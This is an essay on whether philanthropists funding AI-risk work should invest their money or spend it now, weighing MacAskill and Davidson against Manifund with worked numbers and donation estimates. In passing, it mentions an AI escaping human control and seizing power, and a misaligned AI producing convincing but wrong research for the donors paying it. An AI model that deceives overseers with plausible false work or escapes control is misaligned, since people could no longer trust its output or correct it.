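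People may also need their savings early. *Open Thread 415* warns that people in the first industries AI disrupts could have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough to help them, and that their money could run out before then. Banks and courts would probably still be working in those years, so the property-rights objection applies least to this use of savings. Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if they meet every material desire, yet he mentions in a footnote that he is working hard to build up capital for his daughter.

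### Planning around the futures where savings count

One reply to Kokotajlo was that savers should concentrate on futures that could last a long time and that they can influence, and could mostly ignore those in which everybody soon dies, since no portfolio helps there.

Ignoring disasters that would wipe out savings makes sense when choosing between investments, such as OpenAI shares and government bonds, but not when choosing between saving and spending. Suppose a saved dollar does 1.5 times as much good as a dollar spent now, provided it survives. With a 90% chance of survival, it is worth 1.35 present dollars, so saving is better. With a 60% chance, it is worth only 0.9, so spending is better. If a saved dollar would do five times as much good, saving is better whenever the chance of survival is above 20%. Only someone with very strong reasons to save can therefore ignore most disasters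 when making this choice.

The person who made the suggestion accepted that such futures lower the value of saving compared with spending, but thought the effect was small unless those futures are likely. Many people in this debate think they are. For example, *thoughts on the eve of agi* puts the chance that AI escapes human control and seizes power at more than even, then sets that future aside because there is no way to prepare for it. Of the remaining futures, it considers one most worth planning for, in which human work is worthless and the best strategy is to build up capital beforehand. But at those odds, a saved dollar has to do more than twice as much good as a present one in the futures where it survives to be worth saving. The writer, a student, decided against blindly accumulating money and resolved to meet more people, try more things and study more subjects while there was still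 time.

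## Whether AI-risk funds should be invested or spent now

In July 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill argued that large donors should keep most of their money invested for now. On a podcast with Tom Davidson, his colleague at the research group Forethought, he said the best time to spend it would be during an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress that begins when AI takes over AI research. In August Manifund, a website that funds charitable projects, replied that donors should spend much more money and spend it much sooner. MacAskill's argument covers many causes, but the two sides disagree most sharply over AI-risk funds.

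### The case for waiting

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Davidson suggest that investors who expect transformative AI could plausibly make 10 to 100 times their money, because markets don't seem to expect it. The top of that range looks hard to reach from today's prices. The AI company Anthropic went public in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion. A hundredfold rise would make it worth $150 trillion, more than the world's annual output.

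Besides earning investment returns, a fund that waits might be able to use its money more effectively. An organisation that receives a large grant today has to find, hire and train people, which limits how fast it can grow. AI that could fully replace those people would remove that limit. If a fund grew tenfold and AI did research at a tenth of today's cost, the fund could buy a hundred times as much research as it can now. MacAskill and Davidson would have AI do research on information security, interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI systems) and defences against biological weapons. They also expect bargains during a period when intellectual work has become cheap but large institutions have not yet adapted.

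They therefore reject the idea that donors must spend everything before AGI arrives. A paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, summarised in Forethought's *Our research*, describes how AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make many decisions that would be hard to reverse. Money could still influence those decisions after AI had taken over much of the research.

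MacAskill and Davidson think the case for investing is much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that a person with $10,000 can find an excellent project that needs that amount, while a billionaire soon runs out of excellent projects to fund. MacAskill and Davidson also discuss the danger that donors' values will change while they wait. A donor could guard against this by irrevocably giving control of the money to an independent foundation. MacAskill's largest worry is that donors may have to learn how to give at scale through a series of real-world attempts, which AI could not speed up however cheap its labour became.

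He also doesn't want donors to stop giving. He thinks some of the best uses of money today are those that will let donors give more, and more effectively, when the intelligence explosion comes.

The podcast presented this as early-stage research. As of late November 2026, none of the newest papers on Forethought's list was about the timing of giving. MacAskill returned to the subject that October in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), where he and Mia Taylor discussed buying AI labour during the explosion and why wealthy donors should consider handing much of their giving to others.

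### Manifund's reply

In a draft that Manifund saw, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund proposes 30–50%, which for a donor with $10 billion is $3–5 billion instead of $500 million.

Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, which Carol N (2026) also posted on a forum, argues that other donors' money will grow faster than the investments of a donor who waits. Most people who expect transformative AI and plan to give later already own AI shares, and many of them can't sell yet.

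Suppose a donor has $1 billion and could provide half of this year's funding. Another $100 billion a year will arrive later, all of it now held in AI shares. If those shares rise tenfold, the donor will have $10 billion, but the other money will have grown to $1 trillion a year, so the donor would provide only about 1% of the total. Manifund assumes that impact is proportional to a donor's share of funding, so waiting would make the donor about fifty times less effective.

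The $100 billion figure may be too high. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. At $37 billion, the donor's later share would be just under 3%. Much of the new money will go to causes unrelated to AI risk. But the donor would get back to a 50% share only if yearly funding for AI safety, including the donor's own $10 billion, stayed at or below $20 billion, which is 2% of Manifund's $1 trillion.

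A more doubtful assumption is that a given share of funding does equal good in both years. If cheap AI labour let the whole field achieve fifty times as much later, 1% of the later funding would do as much good as 50% of today's. MacAskill's case holds only if the improvement is roughly that large, or if there is much less crowding than Manifund expects.

Manifund also argues that some things take time however much money is available. New organisations have to work out what to do, build trust among their staff and earn outsiders' respect. Donors need practice too, and can learn from the results of their early grants. Manifund therefore sees little difference between ordinary giving today and the preparatory spending that MacAskill favours.

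MacAskill thinks today's good opportunities might absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund thinks they could absorb far more, and points to the $20 billion it expected campaigns to spend on the 2026 American elections. That spending shows that politics can absorb a lot of money, but not that additional spending would produce wiser leaders. Manifund would also benefit from early giving, since one of its suggestions is a $100 million donation to its own grantmaking programme.

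### How much money is coming

Since that exchange, Anthropic's stock market listing has made the expected wave of donations easier to measure. The table's figures for Anthropic come from Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The value of the holdings of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

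| Source of money | Approximate value | Limits on spending it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company has announced no timetable |
| Anthropic employees' pledges, with company matching | $70 billion | Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Pledges by Anthropic's seven cofounders | $112 billion | The founders can withdraw them, and may have to wait up to a year to sell |
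| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | Nearly all of it is a stake in OpenAI |

The first two values use Anthropic's share price on November 23, 2026, the third uses its listing price, and the last is from the end of 2025. Together they total more than $400 billion. None of these sums is reserved for AI risk.

Current spending on AI safety is tiny by comparison. A rough 2025 estimate put it in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year, including about $100 million for technical research. If the holders of the $400 billion paid out 5% a year and gave a tenth of that to AI risk, they would add about $2 billion a year, several times the 2025 total.

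Large holdings don't guarantee large grants. The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year, though it had only taken its current form that October. Its grantmaking has since sped up. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion of grants over the past eight months and has paid out hundreds of millions. The $1 billion is still only 0.6% of its holdings.

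Anthropic's founders could also change their minds about their pledges, which the company describes in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Many employees may put their shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no yearly payout requirement. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

During these delays, money for AI safety is still scarce. A donor who can give in early 2027 may be able to fund projects that newly rich Anthropic employees would gladly support a year later, but that might have lost their staff by then. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, says it wants to spend faster because funding is expected to grow. Spending faster would reduce the shortage.

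### Why a later dollar may do less

People who urge holders of AI-company shares to sell and donate accept that the shares may do very well, but argue that early grants can grow too. If a programme trains 20 safety researchers this year, some of them can mentor next year's class, which could then be much larger. A donor who waits three years can pay for more places but can't supply the mentors needed to make them useful.

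The same reasoning applies to politics, where relationships take years to build and small laws can prepare the way for larger ones. The US Civil Rights Act of 1957 was narrow, but it set precedents for the much stronger laws of 1964 and 1965.

Opponents of regulation may grow rich as well. According to the 2025 estimate, AI safety advocates spent about $10 million a year on influencing American policy, while figures in the AI industry had announced plans to spend more than $100 million against regulation. If both sides hold AI shares and those shares rise tenfold, the advocates would have $100 million a year and their opponents more than $1 billion, so the advocates would still be outspent by the same ratio. Money might also have less influence on policy once voters care strongly about AI, since politicians would then have more reason to follow public opinion.

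One reply is that donors will know more in a year. In a commenter's example, $1 given to the donor's favourite project now does as much good as $1.70 given to it next year. If the donor had to fund that project either way, waiting would be justified only by an expected return above 70%. But the donor may find a better project by next year. In the example, the freedom to switch makes $1.40 next year worth as much as $1.70 tied to the original project, so the donor should wait if the expected return is above 40%.

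These numbers are invented, but they show how much the value of learning can change the answer. Waiting could be better if MacAskill is right about returns, because tenfold growth over three years is about 115% a year, well above either threshold. For giving early to be better at that return, $1 given now would have to do more good than $2.15 given next year.

Others answered that donors learn mostly from what people do with their grants, so if everyone waits for better information, nobody funds the work that would produce it. One commenter had put money into a donor-advised fund and regretted it a year later. Such a fund can give only to registered charities, which often rules out political groups, and by then the best opportunities seemed to be elsewhere. Waiting therefore preserves a donor's choices only if the money is kept somewhere without such restrictions.

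### Mission hedging and short timelines

AI shares might also suit these donors as a form of mission hedging, which means holding assets that pay most when the problem a donor wants to solve is at its worst. If AI advances faster than expected, the world will be less prepared and AI shares will probably rise, so donors who own them would have the most money when AI risk is highest.

Investing AI-risk funds in AI shares works only if money is still useful when the shares rise. They are likely to rise fastest when transformative AI is close, which is also when donors have the least time left to start projects. If transformative AI turns out to be far away, AI shares will probably do less well, and a donor who sold them early will have given up less.

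Suppose AI shares grow tenfold in a fast future and double in a slow one, and the two futures are equally likely. In the slow future, a later dollar does half as much good as a present one, so investing a dollar gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as spending it now. The answer then depends on the fast future:

- If danger makes each later dollar twice as useful, investing gives 10 × 2 = 20. The average across the two futures is 10.5, so mission hedging is an excellent idea.
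- If there is too little time to use the money well and each later dollar is only 0.05 times as useful, investing gives 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The average is 0.75, and spending now is better.

The investment returns are the same in both cases. Mission hedging therefore relies on a claim about what money can accomplish in a crisis, and evidence that AI shares rise in a crisis can't establish that claim.

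AI safety donors also share a risk because so much of their expected wealth is in Anthropic. Its shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading. A collapse would hurt many safety organisations at once, as happened in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed and its founder's giving ended. Donors who want to profit from fast AI progress without relying on one company can hold shares in several, such as chipmakers and cloud providers.

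In 2021, Michael Dickens modelled how donors should divide their money between safety research and investments when they don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will be enough. He found that the sooner they expect AGI, the faster they should spend. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a more detailed model in 2022. In it, donors buy research and influence, with diminishing returns to each, and the chance of a good outcome depends on how much of both has built up when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that donors together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They thought the actual rate was at most 3%.

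Spending at those rates for three years would use up between 14% and 73% of a fund that earned nothing. Manifund's 30–50% is inside that range, and MacAskill's 5% is well below it. But a donor who expects returns of 10 to 100 times would probably get a lower spending rate from the same model.

Both models predate ChatGPT, and forecasters now expect AGI much sooner. Shorter timelines favour spending now unless they also bring much higher returns, as MacAskill and Davidson expect. Suppose a fund earns 7% a year, and each year there is a 5% chance that the time for useful spending runs out. Waiting a year multiplies the fund's expected value to the donor by 1.07 × 0.95, or about 1.02, so waiting is slightly better. If the yearly chance is 25%, the result is about 0.80 and spending is clearly better. The fund would then have to earn 33% a year for waiting to break even, or 100% if the chance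 were 50%.

### What late money can buy, and for whom

Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers". In a passage that Denkenberger quoted in a comment on Carol N's post, Mowshowitz argued that by the time the investments pay off, either people will be dead or will have lost control of the outcome, or things will be going well, funding will be plentiful and "the points of highest leverage will be gone". He thinks investing in AI to give more later is a bad bet and may also speed up the danger, but he doesn't object to people investing for their own use or to donors hedging across different futures.

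Mowshowitz's list leaves out the period that matters most to MacAskill, when AI can already do research but the outcome is still undecided. Money could be very useful then if the period lasts several years and anyone can hire the best AI systems, but it might be almost useless if the period lasts a few months or the companies keep their best systems for themselves.

Whether to invest or spend now may depend on the kind of alignment work being funded. Alignment work aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought distinguishes experiments, conceptual research and direct work on making a particular AI system safer. An outside donor could pay AIs to do conceptual research, and perhaps to run experiments. Direct work requires access to the system, and its developer decides who gets access.

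Some experiments will also be slow however much AI labor a donor can buy. Suppose a project needs 12 months of human work and another 12 months of waiting for results. AI that did all the human work instantly would cut the project from 24 months to 12. If the critical period lasted only six months, the project would have to start before that period to finish in time.

Donors who wait and pay AIs to do alignment research would also need to know whether they could trust those AIs. Manifund thinks giving a powerful AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds a lot like letting AI take over. A misaligned AI might produce research that looked convincing but was wrong. Donors could reduce this problem by paying now for better ways to check AI's work, which would make their later donations more useful.

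Carol N traces the disagreement partly to what MacAskill wants to achieve. He thinks futures in which humanity survives vary so much in quality that aiming for the best ones may be worth more than making survival more likely. For example, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but the typical future after that is only 10% as good as the best one. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 to the expected value of the future. Making the surviving future 11% as good instead of 10% adds 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008, which is eight times as much. A donor who could do either for the same price would do more good by improving the surviving future.

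That donor has a much better reason to wait, because decisions about who controls advanced AI, how to treat digital minds and who may claim resources in space could come late in the transition, when it may be clearer how to influence them. The fund would still have to survive any catastrophe and avoid expropriation, and many other donors might support the same work.

A donor trying to prevent a catastrophe has less reason to wait, because some of the work is slow. Denkenberger's examples are growing crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He wants this work done long before AGI because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to rise sharply as AGI approaches.
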